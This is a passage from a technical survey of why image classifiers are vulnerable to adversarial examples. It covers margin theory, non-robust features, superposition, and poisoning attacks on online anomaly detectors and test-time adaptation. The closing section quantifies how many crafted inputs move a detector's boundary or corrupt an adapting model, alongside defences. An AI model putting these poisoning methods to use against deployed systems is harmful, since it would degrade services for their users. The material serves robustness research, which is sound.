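The numerator settles at a constant that depends on the starting values. The denominator keeps growing, but only like ln(t), because the gradient shrinks exponentially as the scores rise. If the numerator is 1, bringing the boundary within 0.01 of the centre requires a denominator of 100, which takes on the order of 10⁴³ steps. In 10,000 simulated runs with a standard random start, 2,368 learned to classify both points, and the numerator reached at least 1 in about a tenth of those.

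The same rate was already known for linear classifiers. Smorodinsky and colleagues call theirs the first explicit proof for a non-linear network, and they consider it unlikely that larger networks converge faster. With a numerator of 1 and the step size of 0.05 used in the simulations, the formula puts the margin in their example less than a tenth below the best possible after a million steps. Slow convergence therefore explains why training does not reach the best margin, but it does not explain why changes too small for people to see can move an image across a classifier's boundary.

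The theoretical results are also mixed. In 2025 Hancheng Min and René Vidal proved that gradient flow finds robust solutions for some clustered data if the ReLU is replaced with a polynomial version. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space*, found that training with larger steps and smaller batches produces networks that divide the input space into fewer regions. They counted regions partly because computing a network's exact margin is intractable in general, which also makes these theories hard to test.

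### Fitting wrong labels

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) used a simple experiment to isolate the effect of fitting errors in the data. He generated images the same size as those in CIFAR-10, each either all black (coded as −1) or all white (+1). He added random noise of up to 0.1 to each pixel and gave 10% of the images the wrong label. A linear rule can separate black from white in this setting even if an attacker changes every pixel by up to 0.9.

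Nakkiran trained a ResNet18, a common convolutional network, on 10,000 of these images until it reproduced 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.01 then flipped its prediction on almost every test image. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust.

Geometry partly explains the small margins. Two white images differ by at most 0.2 at any pixel. If one is labeled "white" and the other "black", a network that fits both must place a boundary between them, so at least one has a margin of 0.1 or less. With about 1,000 wrong labels, the network must do this throughout the data. The way this network fits those errors brings the margins down to 0.01 and makes them small around nearly every new image, which geometry alone does not require.

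The experiment proves that adversarial examples can arise where the data have no inherently fragile direction, but not that label errors cause most of them in practice. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who attribute much of the problem to non-robust features, accepted the result but replied that those features would remain a cause even if bugs such as label errors were fixed.

### The region a network assigns to a class

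All these accounts concern the boundary near the data. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, published in March 2026 by Alessandro Salvatore, Stanislav Fort and Surya Ganguli, instead considers every possible image that a network confidently puts in a class, meaning with a probability above 0.9. The researchers call this set the perceptual manifold of the class. To sample from it, they start from random noise and follow the gradient that raises the probability until it passes 0.9.

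Strictly speaking, this region always has as many dimensions as the image has values, because a small enough change in any direction keeps the probability above 0.9. What the researchers estimate is how widely it spreads, and they use two measures. The participation ratio is

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance of the samples along their i-th principal direction. Three equal variances give a value of 3, while variances of 1, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 1.04. The two-nearest-neighbour measure divides each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to the nearest. In d dimensions, the share of samples whose ratio exceeds μ is μ⁻ᵈ, so ratios close to 1 indicate a high dimension. An accurate estimate takes a number of samples that grows exponentially with d, and the results for networks are therefore lower bounds.

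On CIFAR-10, where an image has 3,072 values, the averages were as follows.

| | Participation ratio | Two-nearest-neighbour dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Ordinary network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Most robust networks | about 250 | at least 150 |

The ordinary network classified 94.78% of test images correctly and had a robust accuracy of 0%. Most of the images in its perceptual manifolds look like noise to a person. The researchers argue that each manifold is extensive enough to pass close to every possible image, so a picture of a dog is always near the "cat" manifold.

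They support the argument with a toy model in which the region is a d-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre in a D-dimensional cube of side 1. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

Here R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The squared difference between two random coordinates averages 1/6, so each dimension that the ellipsoid lacks adds 1/6 to the squared distance. Within the ellipsoid's dimensions, only the distance beyond its surface counts. For D = 3,072, the researchers estimate a squared distance of about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid and about 50 for a full-dimensional one.

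The trend supports their argument, but the size of the effect does not match real attacks. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while changing all 3,072 values in an image by 8/255 moves it only about 1.7, which is enough to fool an ordinary network nearly every time.

The researchers then tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks whose robust accuracy ranged from 0% to more than 70%. The more robust networks had lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds, and the search had to travel further from random noise to reach them. ImageNet networks showed the same pattern. In a few of the lowest-dimensional cases, the samples were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer.

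This correlation does not establish that high dimension causes fragility. No experiment lowered the dimension while leaving the rest of the training unchanged. Developers had trained the robust networks to resist attacks, and that training could have reduced the dimension as a side effect. The confidence threshold of 0.9 is also stricter for robust networks. Ordinary networks are often at least 95% confident on natural images, whereas robust ones are typically 60% to 70% confident, so a robust network's region contains only inputs on which it is unusually confident. The two measurements are also not independent, because if the search succeeds after a short move, the samples are still almost pure noise, which already has a very high dimension. A convincing test would be to train a network to have low-dimensional regions without showing it any adversarial examples, then attack it.

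### Whether a robust boundary is possible at all

In the tilting example, the gradient flow results and the black-and-white images, a robust classifier exists but training does not find it. Other theorems concern data for which no classifier can be robust.

*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) starts with data on the surface of a high-dimensional sphere. If a region covers half the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in 1,000 dimensions, at least 99.6% of the surface lies within 0.1 of that region, whatever its shape. So if a classifier assigns one class to half the surface or less, the other labels cover at least half, and almost every point in that class is within 0.1 of a point with a different label, however the classifier was trained.

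The argument requires data that are spread out. If the density of a class is nowhere more than V times what it would be under an even spread, then in n dimensions a random member is either misclassified or within ε of a different label with probability at least

1 − V √(π/8) exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

In the example, this guarantee vanishes once V reaches about 236, and real images are likely to be far more concentrated than that. Shafahi and colleagues point out that neighbouring pixels in MNIST digits are highly correlated, which concentrates the images near simple, low-dimensional surfaces. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018), which proves limits of this kind for uniformly distributed data, notes that no such result at the time covered realistic images or voices.

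For images treated as points in a cube, with pixel values from 0 to 1, the corresponding bound is useful in the ℓ2 norm but guarantees nothing under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, even for uniformly distributed data.

Shafahi and colleagues also tried to separate the limits set by data from the flaws of training. They enlarged MNIST digits by copying pixels, and proved that this leaves the best achievable robustness unchanged if the budget grows in proportion to the image's width. Ordinary networks nevertheless became much easier to fool as the images grew, so training was at fault. Adversarially trained networks followed the predicted scaling. With or without adversarial training, CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool than networks for MNIST digits enlarged to nearly the same number of values. The researchers attributed this at least partly to the greater variety of the CIFAR-10 images. They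 concluded that whether adversarial examples are inevitable is an ill-posed question, because the answer depends on the data, the norm and the budget.

A robust classifier may also exist but be impossible to learn from the data available. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied two classes centred on opposite points, with normally distributed noise around each. Suppose each example has 10,000 features, the centres have entries of +1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. A classifier that uses a single example from one class as its weight vector will label new examples almost perfectly, because the noise in the weights mostly cancels when the classifier adds up all 10,000 terms.

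An attacker can choose a perturbation that keeps the noise in the weights from cancelling. The typical score is about 10,000, but the absolute values of the weights add up to roughly 40,000, mostly because of noise, so an ℓ∞ perturbation of about 0.25 brings the score to zero. Averaging 100 examples cuts the noise in each weight to 0.5 and raises the necessary perturbation to about 0.99, close to the ideal value of 1. Noise from a small sample in effect tilts the boundary, and more data reduces the tilt.

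For noise of about this relative size, Schmidt and colleagues proved that robust learning against a fixed ε takes on the order of √d times as many examples as ordinary learning, up to a logarithmic factor. This lower bound applies to every learning algorithm, but only for normally distributed data. When they used inputs that are always +1 or −1 instead, linear classifiers still needed many more examples for robustness, but a classifier that first rounded each input to +1 or −1 did not. MNIST images are nearly black and white, which may be why robustness is comparatively easy on them.

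Results on CIFAR-10 fit the sample-size account better. An adversarially trained network resisted attacks on almost all its training images, but its robust accuracy on new images was only 47%. Leading methods now add synthetic images to the training set, and one of the 18 networks in the perceptual-manifold comparison reached 71%. Architectures and training methods have also changed, so the extra data can explain only part of the improvement.

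## Whether adversarial perturbations carry real information about the classes

In the tilted-boundary example, the classifier was accidentally sensitive to x₂, which had nothing to do with the classes. But a perturbation might also work by changing a feature that does distinguish the classes and is too faint for people to see. Better training could remove an accidental sensitivity without lowering accuracy. If the perturbation alters real evidence, however, a robust classifier may have to do without that evidence, and networks trained separately on the same data are likely to share the weakness.

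Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that much of classifiers' vulnerability to adversarial examples comes from their reliance on features that help predict the class but that small perturbations can change. Their experiments started a dispute that continues.

### Useful features that a small change can reverse

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. Let the label y be +1 for class A and −1 for class B. A feature is ρ-useful, for some positive ρ, if

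E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over the data. It is γ-robustly useful if the average stays at γ or more when an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation δ for each input:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

A non-robust feature is useful for classifying natural inputs, but its average correlation with the correct label falls below zero under the worst perturbations within an attacker's budget. The attacker can therefore make the feature point to the wrong class.

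Suppose input x₁ averages 1 in class A and −1 in class B, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. Input x₂ averages 0.001 in class A and −0.001 in class B, with a standard deviation of 0.0005. After scaling, x₂ is the better predictor, with a usefulness of 0.89 compared with 0.71 for x₁. But an attacker who can move each input by 0.002 can reduce the usefulness of x₂ to −0.89 while barely affecting that of x₁.

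Ordinary training does not discourage reliance on x₂. If x₁ and x₂ are independent and normally distributed, the most accurate classifier weights each by its mean divided by its variance, which gives x₁ a weight of 1 and x₂ a weight of 4,000. This classifier labels 98.7% of inputs correctly, but its margin at the centre of each class is only 0.00125.

Ilyas and colleagues worked out what adversarial training does to data of this kind. For small ℓ2 budgets, and in a slightly relaxed version of the problem, the classifier behaves as if each variance σ² had grown to

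½σ² + 1/λ + √(σ²/λ + ¼σ⁴)

where 1/λ increases with the budget. If 1/λ is 0.01, the weight on x₂ drops from 4,000 to about 0.1. The margin at the class centres rises to about 1, and accuracy falls to 84%, because the classifier has given up its best evidence.

Nakkiran objected that this definition of a non-robust feature is too broad to be informative. Under a budget of 0.02, the score x₁ + 100x₂ from the tilted-boundary example counts as a useful, non-robust feature, although x₂ was pure noise and all the information came from x₁. The definition alone therefore cannot distinguish real evidence about the classes from accidental sensitivity to noise, so the case for real evidence has to rest on experiments.

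### Removing fragile features from the training data

Ilyas and colleagues first tried to build a version of CIFAR-10 in which only robust features predict the label. They proceeded as follows.

1. Train a network adversarially, and let g(x) be its internal representation of an image x.
2. For each training image x with label y, pick another training image at random as a starting point.
3. Adjust the starting image over 1,000 gradient steps to bring its representation as close as possible to g(x).
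4. Store the adjusted image with the label y.

Features of the starting image that the robust network doesn't use should stay unchanged, and since the researchers picked that image at random, those features are unrelated to y. As a control, they built a second data set in the same way from an ordinary network. They then trained new networks on both sets without adversarial training and attacked them with perturbations of limited ℓ2 size.

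| Training | Accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, images built from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images built from the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0% |

Changing only the images raised robust accuracy at the smaller budget from about 4% to 48%, so gradient descent and network design cannot be the whole cause of fragility. But the new network is still far less robust than the one that supplied the representations, and the gap widens under stronger attacks. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the experiment with ℓ∞ attacks in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026). At 8/255, the new network's robust accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained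 one. Most of the successful attacks on the new network again worked through non-robust features. Their explanation is that robust features are partly made up of non-robust ones, which ordinary training picks up again.

### Learning from images with the wrong labels

The better-known experiment tests the perturbations directly.

1. Train an ordinary network.
2. Choose a target class t for each training image, either at random or by a fixed shift to the next class in the list, so that every dog becomes a "frog".
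3. Use PGD to perturb the image until the network classifies it as t. The ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 was 0.5, or about 2.3 gray levels per value if spread evenly.
4. Store the perturbed image with the label t.
5. Train a new network on these images alone, then test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks like the old one with the wrong labels. Ilyas and colleagues also ran the test on a subset of ImageNet grouped into nine broad classes.

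| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The shifted-label result is lower, but it is stronger evidence that the perturbations carry real information about the classes. In that training set the visible content of an image predicts its label perfectly, since every picture of a dog is labelled "frog". A network that learned from visible shapes would therefore label ordinary dogs as frogs and get almost every test image wrong. The new network instead learned to recognize frogs from faint patterns that PGD had added to pictures of dogs. It labelled 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly and gave the shifted label to only 16.2%.

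The outcome reversed when Ilyas and colleagues computed the perturbations with an adversarially trained network. The new network gave the correct label to 5.8% of test images and the shifted label to 65.5%. Small perturbations designed against a robust network evidently contain little that another network can use.

The size of the effect depends on the set-up. Crawford and colleagues reached 33.4% accuracy with shifted labels. Nakkiran, using an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, reached 23.7%, and his network gave the shifted label more often than the correct one, to 40.4% of images. All three results are well above the 10% expected from guessing, so the perturbations do carry information about the classes. It is less certain whether a network relies on that information more than on the visible content.

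### Perturbations that teach nothing

If perturbations work by altering real features, they should also fool other networks that learned those features. Ilyas and colleagues proposed this explanation of transfer and tested it by training five architectures on the shifted-label images. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from these images.

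Nakkiran then showed that adversarial examples need not work this way. He attacked a network f while holding ten similar networks, f₁ to f₁₀, to the correct answer. The perturbed image x′ had to minimise

L(f, x′, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x′, y)

The first term pushes f's prediction towards the wrong class t. The second term keeps the ten networks' predictions at the correct class y, so patterns that these networks share with f don't help the attacker.

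The perturbations fooled f 98.6% of the time, compared with 99.6% for ordinary PGD. But on a newly trained network not used in the attack, they produced the chosen wrong class only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for PGD. Nakkiran also used them to build a training set with shifted labels. The network trained on it labelled 2.5% of ordinary images correctly and gave the shifted label to 75.9%, so it had learned only the visible content.

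He concluded that PGD finds features but that bugs are abundant too. He used "bug" to mean a flaw in one particular network that corresponds to nothing in the data. He had made a similar point using his black-and-white images with wrong labels.

In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to features. They said Nakkiran's data fitted their account of transfer, since classifiers learned nothing from the perturbations that did not transfer.

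Crawford and colleagues estimated how common each type is by training four more copies of a network from different random starts and averaging their outputs. For each adversarial example, they measured how far the perturbation moved the average output, then divided by the typical distance between natural images of the two classes. A value near 1 means that the perturbation moves the average output about as far as a real change of class would, and a value near 0 means that it affects only the attacked network.

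On CIFAR-10, 64.3% of successful attacks had a value below 0.1 at a budget of 1/255, compared with 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Most successful perturbations at the smallest budget are therefore bugs, but almost none are bugs at 8/255, the budget that researchers usually test.

The measure assumes that transfer is a sign of real features, but two other results support the distinction. Crawford and colleagues applied random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes to adversarial images. Ordinary PGD examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, while 85.7% of those made by Nakkiran's method went back to the correct one. They also tried sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a model towards weights where small changes barely affect the loss. It cut the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%, but the average ℓ2 perturbation needed to alter shared features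 stayed at 0.38, so a defence can evidently remove many bugs without making the features less fragile. Adversarial training raised that average to 1.61.

### Other ways for the labels to leak through

Another worry is that the new network learned from something other than non-robust features. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) looked for faint traces of robust features.

Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and PGD can move it by 0.1. With random labels, the feature at first has no relation to the label. PGD then raises it by 0.1 in every image labelled "cat" and lowers it by 0.1 in every image labelled "dog", which creates a weak but correct association. With shifted labels, PGD cannot create this association, because a dog labelled "cat" only moves from −1 to −0.9, which still indicates a dog.

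Goh trained a new linear classifier on only ten linear features taken from a robust linear classifier. With random labels, it reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. Goh compared this with 88%, which appears to be the ImageNet figure; the matching CIFAR-10 result is 63.3%. The 23.5% is a lower bound on leakage, because non-linear features might leak more. With shifted labels, the classifier reached 6.81%, which is below chance, so Goh found no leakage there and judged it plausible that non-robust features produced most of the accuracy. The argument of Ilyas and colleagues therefore rests mainly on the shifted-label experiment.

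Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the perturbations were necessary. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, after which its test accuracy was 63.1%. He then had it label all 50,000 training images and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered images with the first network's wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the normal test set.

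In another test, a network trained on handwritten digits labelled pictures of clothing as digits, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on these pictures and labels recognised 91% of handwritten digits. Wallace concluded that all these experiments are forms of distillation, in which one network is trained to reproduce another's outputs.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that the networks pass features from one to the next, as they had claimed. If a half-trained network associates green backgrounds with frogs, it will label a horse in a field "frog", and the next network will learn the same association, which is often correct. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's images carried the labels the original network gave them, yet a network trained on those images learned nothing from them.

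The two experiments also differ in how the labels arise. Wallace's network mislabelled images that already resembled the wrong class in some way. In the shifted-label set, every dog is labelled "frog" whatever it looks like, so the evidence for "frog" has to come from the perturbation. Wallace's result shows that high accuracy after training on wrong labels does not by itself prove anything about adversarial examples, but it does not account for the shifted-label result.

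### Whether the features belong to the data alone

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argued that a real feature should be useful to more than one kind of learning. They trained new networks, without labels, on images of the kind that Ilyas and colleagues had built from an ordinary network's representations. The networks learned either to match altered copies of the same image (contrastive learning), to fill in hidden patches, or to remove noise. Li, Wang and colleagues then tested whether a linear classifier could identify the classes from each network's representation.

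On CIFAR-10, contrastive learning from these images reached 43% of the accuracy it reached from the originals. The lowest figure for any method was 31%, compared with 79% for images built from a robust network. Adversarial examples transferred well between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the architecture was the same. Li and colleagues describe non-robust features as shortcuts specific to one way of learning.

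The patterns could still be real, since a method trained without labels is unlikely to keep a faint pattern just because it predicts them. But the result does show that the data alone do not determine which patterns a network will use. Engstrom and colleagues had already allowed for this when they wrote that some features might be learnable only by certain architectures.

### More features than dimensions

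Superposition offers an explanation based on how a network stores what it has learned. In research on this subject, a feature is a concept that the network represents as a direction in its internal activations. With as many dimensions as features, all the directions can be perpendicular, and changing one feature leaves the others alone. Superposition is the storage of more features than there are dimensions, which forces some of the directions to overlap. If vᵢ is the direction of feature i and aᵢ its strength, reading feature j from the activations gives

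aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

where the sum covers every other feature. This extra sum is called interference. It is usually small because most features are absent from any one input, but an attacker can activate features in combinations that never occur naturally.

This can produce a wrong answer. Suppose an input contains some amount of evidence, possibly zero, for each of four classes, A, B, C and D, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. The network has only two dimensions, so it stores the evidence for A minus the evidence for C in one, and the evidence for B minus the evidence for D in the other. The first number is the score for A, and its negative is the score for C. The second number is the score for B, and its negative is the score for D. This works well as long as most inputs contain evidence for only one class.

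Suppose the evidence is 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B, 0.1 for C and 0.2 for D. The network stores A minus C and B minus D, which gives (0.5, 0.1), and answers A. An attacker lowers the evidence for A and D by 0.11 and raises it for B and C by 0.11. The evidence is then 0.49 for A, 0.41 for B, 0.21 for C and 0.09 for D, so A is still correct. But the network stores (0.28, 0.32) and answers B. With a separate dimension for each class, it would still have answered A. Half of the changes are to C and D, which seem irrelevant to a choice between A and B.

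### Testing superposition

In August 2025 Gorton and Lewis extended a toy model that Nelson Elhage and colleagues had published in 2022. The model compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and is trained to reconstruct them. It fits more features into those dimensions when each feature is rarer in the data, so experimenters can control superposition by changing the sparsity. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 models at different levels of sparsity and attacked each with perturbations one-tenth as long as the average input.

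These models reconstruct numbers rather than choose between classes, so "vulnerability" here means a larger reconstruction error under attack. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where the model stored features in opposite pairs. For attacks calculated from the known feature directions, the correlation was about 0.99. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension.

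Gorton and Lewis could not set the amount of superposition in a real network, ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, so they estimated it with sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a network's activations from a small number of learned features. The autoencoders were more accurate on adversarially trained networks, which Gorton and Lewis took as a sign of less superposition. But those activations might also be easier to rebuild simply because they vary in fewer directions. In the last group of layers, PGD examples activated 351 features on average, compared with 126 for clean images. Gorton and Lewis consider superposition a major factor and possibly the main one, but they acknowledge that they cannot tell from their evidence how much it contributes in real networks.

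Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, first released in October 2025, used a classification task much like the four-class example. If W is the matrix that compresses the input and w_s and w_t are the directions of the correct class and the target class, the most effective ℓ2 perturbation is proportional to

Wᵀ(w_t − w_s)

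In the example, this gives −1 for A, +1 for B, +1 for C and −1 for D, which is the pattern the attacker used. The perturbations PGD found in trained models had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with those the formula gives, where 1 is a perfect match. When the models had one dimension per class, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded without also changing the correct label.

Whether attacks transferred between separately trained models depended on how similarly the models arranged their features. When the inputs were uncorrelated, each model found its own arrangement and 5% of attacks transferred. When certain pairs of classes tended to appear together, 33% transferred. A stronger pattern of correlations across all the classes led every model to nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

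Stevinson and colleagues then trained image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the final scores. They measured how strongly each attack pushed the score of every uninvolved class, and compared this with the push predicted from interference in the final layer. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. The narrowest network was also much less accurate, at 59% against 89%. In a network without a narrow layer, a strong penalty on large weights had a similar effect. It reduced the number of dimensions the network really used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

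These correlations describe the shape of the attacks, not how easily they succeed. They also cover only the final layer, as the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also notes. Stevinson and colleagues say their experiments show that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but not that it is necessary.

### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations make overlapping predictions.

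| Observation | Non-robust features | Superposition | Bugs of one network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbations transfer | Networks trained on similar data learn the same faint patterns | Similar data lead networks to arrange their features alike | Not expected |
| Perturbations look like noise | The patterns predict the class but mean nothing to people | The attack activates many unrelated features at once | Expected |
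| Networks learn from perturbed images with wrong labels | The perturbation contains evidence for the assigned class | The perturbation activates combinations of useful features | Not expected |
| Some perturbations do not transfer | Requires another cause | Expected where networks arrange features differently | Expected |

Bugs alone cannot explain the shifted-label result, and non-robust features alone cannot explain Nakkiran's perturbations. Superposition is compatible with every row of the table, but Gorton and Lewis have so far only suggested how it might explain learning from wrong labels. It may also work together with non-robust features, since non-robust features concern what the data contain and superposition concerns how a network stores it.

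The two explanations predict different results when a network gets more room to represent features and the data stay the same. If interference is the cause, the network should become more robust. If the data contain fragile but useful patterns, a larger network can still learn them and should stay vulnerable. In the toy task, extra dimensions removed the vulnerability completely. But a standard ResNet-18 is still easy to fool, even though its final representation has 512 dimensions, far more than the ten classes of CIFAR-10 require. Crowding among the classes in the final layer is therefore not necessary for vulnerability. Earlier layers may still be crowded, and testing whether this causes vulnerability would require a way to reduce superposition there without changing anything else.

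Researchers could run another test by repeating the shifted-label experiment on the toy task of Stevinson and colleagues, where it is known exactly which inputs count as evidence for each class. They would perturb inputs against a crowded model, give them the wrong labels and train a new model on them. If the new model classified ordinary inputs correctly, interference alone could explain learning from wrong labels. If it learned only the shifted labels, as Nakkiran's model did, the result on real images would be stronger evidence that the images contain non-robust features.

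## How attacker-supplied data moves the boundary, in training and in use

In the shifted-label experiments, the researchers built the whole training set. An attacker usually supplies only part of the data, so how far the boundary moves depends on how the system weights new data relative to old. An anomaly detector that keeps a running average is simple enough that the movement can be calculated exactly.

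### Dragging a running average

Suppose a detector of malicious web requests represents each request as a point. It has averaged 100 normal requests and accepts any new one within distance 1 of that average, so its decision boundary is a sphere of radius 1. It updates the average with every request it accepts. An attacker has a malicious request at distance 2 from the average and cannot disguise it, so the sphere has to move by 1 before the detector will accept that request. To move the sphere, the attacker sends harmless requests that lie just inside its edge, on the side facing the malicious one.

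The cost of this depends on whether the detector forgets. If old data drop out as new data arrive, the average always covers 100 points. In the simplest version, a new point x changes the average c to

c′ = c + (x − c)/100

A point at the edge is at distance 1 from c, so each such point moves the average by 1/100. Moving the average by 1 takes 100 points, and moving it by 2 takes 200.

If the detector keeps everything, the first attack point is one of 101 and moves the average by 1/101, the second moves it by 1/102, and so on. After i points the shift is

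1/101 + 1/102 + … + 1/(100 + i)

This sum is slightly less than the area under the curve 1/t between 100 and 100 + i, which is ln(1 + i/100). Setting the logarithm to 1 gives i = 100(e − 1), or about 172 points, and setting it to 2 gives i = 100(e² − 1), or about 639. (Adding up the fractions directly gives 173 and 643.) The number of points needed grows exponentially with the distance. A shift of 5 would take more than 14,700 points, compared with 500 for the detector that discards earlier points.

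Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, proved both results, and also that points at the edge are the attacker's best choice. Keeping all the data is a weak remedy because the detector then cannot follow legitimate changes in traffic. They also tried discarding the old point nearest to the new one, which preserves more of the variety in the data. In simulations the shift still grew linearly, and with many dimensions it grew faster than under the simple rule. On real web traffic, with an average over 250 requests and 20 kinds of attack, the shift grew at about half the simple rule's rate.

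These figures assume that the attacker sends all the traffic. Suppose instead that a share ν of the points comes from the attacker and the rest are honest points centred on the original average. Once the average has moved by D, an attack point still pushes it forward in proportion to 1, while an honest point pulls it back, on average, in proportion to D. The two balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, so the expected shift can never exceed

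ν/(1 − ν)

With 5% of the traffic, the attacker can expect to move the average by at most 0.053, however long the attack lasts, and would need half the traffic to move it by 1.

This limit assumes that the detector learns from every honest point, including any left outside the sphere as it moves. Kloft and Laskov also analysed a detector that ignores those points but returns to a saved safe state if its false-alarm rate passes a set threshold. For an attacker with 5% of the traffic and a false-alarm threshold of 1%, the cap rises only to 0.063, so a modest check on false alarms protects this detector far better than a long memory does.

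### Which deployed systems learn from their inputs

The requests move the boundary because the detector uses them in an update. This happens in three kinds of deployed system. In periodic retraining, the operator stores inputs and later trains a new model on them, often after analysts have labelled some. In online learning, the system updates itself after each input, as the running average does. In test-time adaptation, a trained model keeps adjusting itself to unlabelled inputs as it classifies them, usually a batch at a time.

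Developers use test-time adaptation when conditions in use differ from those in training, for instance when a camera meets fog. Many methods work through batch normalisation, a step that rescales the values inside a network. If z is the value of one unit for one image, the step computes

(z − μ)/σ

where μ and σ are the unit's mean and standard deviation. An ordinary network uses figures saved from training, but an adapting network recomputes them from the current batch, so each image affects how the network processes the others. Suppose a batch holds 190 ordinary images, for which a unit averages 0, and 10 malicious images that each give it a value of 10. The batch mean rises to 0.5. An ordinary image with a value of 0.3, which would have stayed positive, now comes out negative.

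Some methods go further and change parameters by gradient descent. The popular method TENT has no labels to learn from, so it minimizes the entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's predictions. This trains the model to assign even higher probability to the classes it already rates as likely.

### Measured attacks on test-time adaptation

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, used this dependence between images to make a network misclassify a picture that the attacker had not touched. They computed the malicious images with projected gradient descent, using the loss for the untouched picture in the same batch. On ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with added noise, blur, fog and similar corruptions, 10 malicious images in a batch of 200 made the network give a randomly chosen picture a randomly chosen wrong label in 92.8% to 99.5% of trials,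 depending on which of six adaptation methods it used. On CIFAR-10-C, the corrupted version of CIFAR-10, 10 malicious images succeeded in only about a quarter of trials, while 40 succeeded in 83% to 93%.

In these trials, Wu and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the model's current parameters and could see every other image in the batch. The malicious images could also look like anything, as long as their pixel values were valid. When each pixel value could change by at most 8/255, the attack needed 32 malicious images instead of 16 to succeed almost every time on ImageNet-C. If the method only recomputes the means and standard deviations, the attack affects only the current batch. Blending in the means and standard deviations saved from training, and using only those saved values in the last few layers, cut the success rate by roughly half with almost no loss of accuracy.

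*Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2023) assumes an attacker with much less knowledge. The attacker knows the adaptation method but can't see the model's parameters or outputs, so they compute the poison on a separate model trained on similar data. One target model adapts by training on a side task, predicting how far an image has been rotated, and the poison is designed to make that prediction as wrong as possible. Ten poisoned images lowered this model's accuracy from 76.20% to 41.83%. When only a tenth of the images in a mixed stream were poisoned, accuracy fell by only 6.13 percentage points. The default perturbation budget was 32/255, four times the usual one.

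Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argued that both experiments overstate the danger. An attacker cannot normally see other users' images or the current parameters of a model that changes with every batch, and cannot deliver all the poison before anyone else uses the service. Their own attacker knows only the model's starting weights, and uses the service's answers to keep a second model, used to craft the poison, close to the real one. They measured the error rate on other users' images in CIFAR-10-C.

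| Adaptation method | No attack | Ordinary adversarial examples | Poison with uncertain predictions | Poison with confident wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 19.7% | 18.6% | 73.9% | 54.1% |
| EATA | 18.0% | 18.2% | 29.7% | 45.2% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 16.9% | 17.5% | 18.1% |

The same network had an error rate of 43.8% without adaptation, so a successful attack on TENT leaves users worse off than no adaptation would. The attack had little effect on CoTTA, whose precautions include averaging its weights over time.

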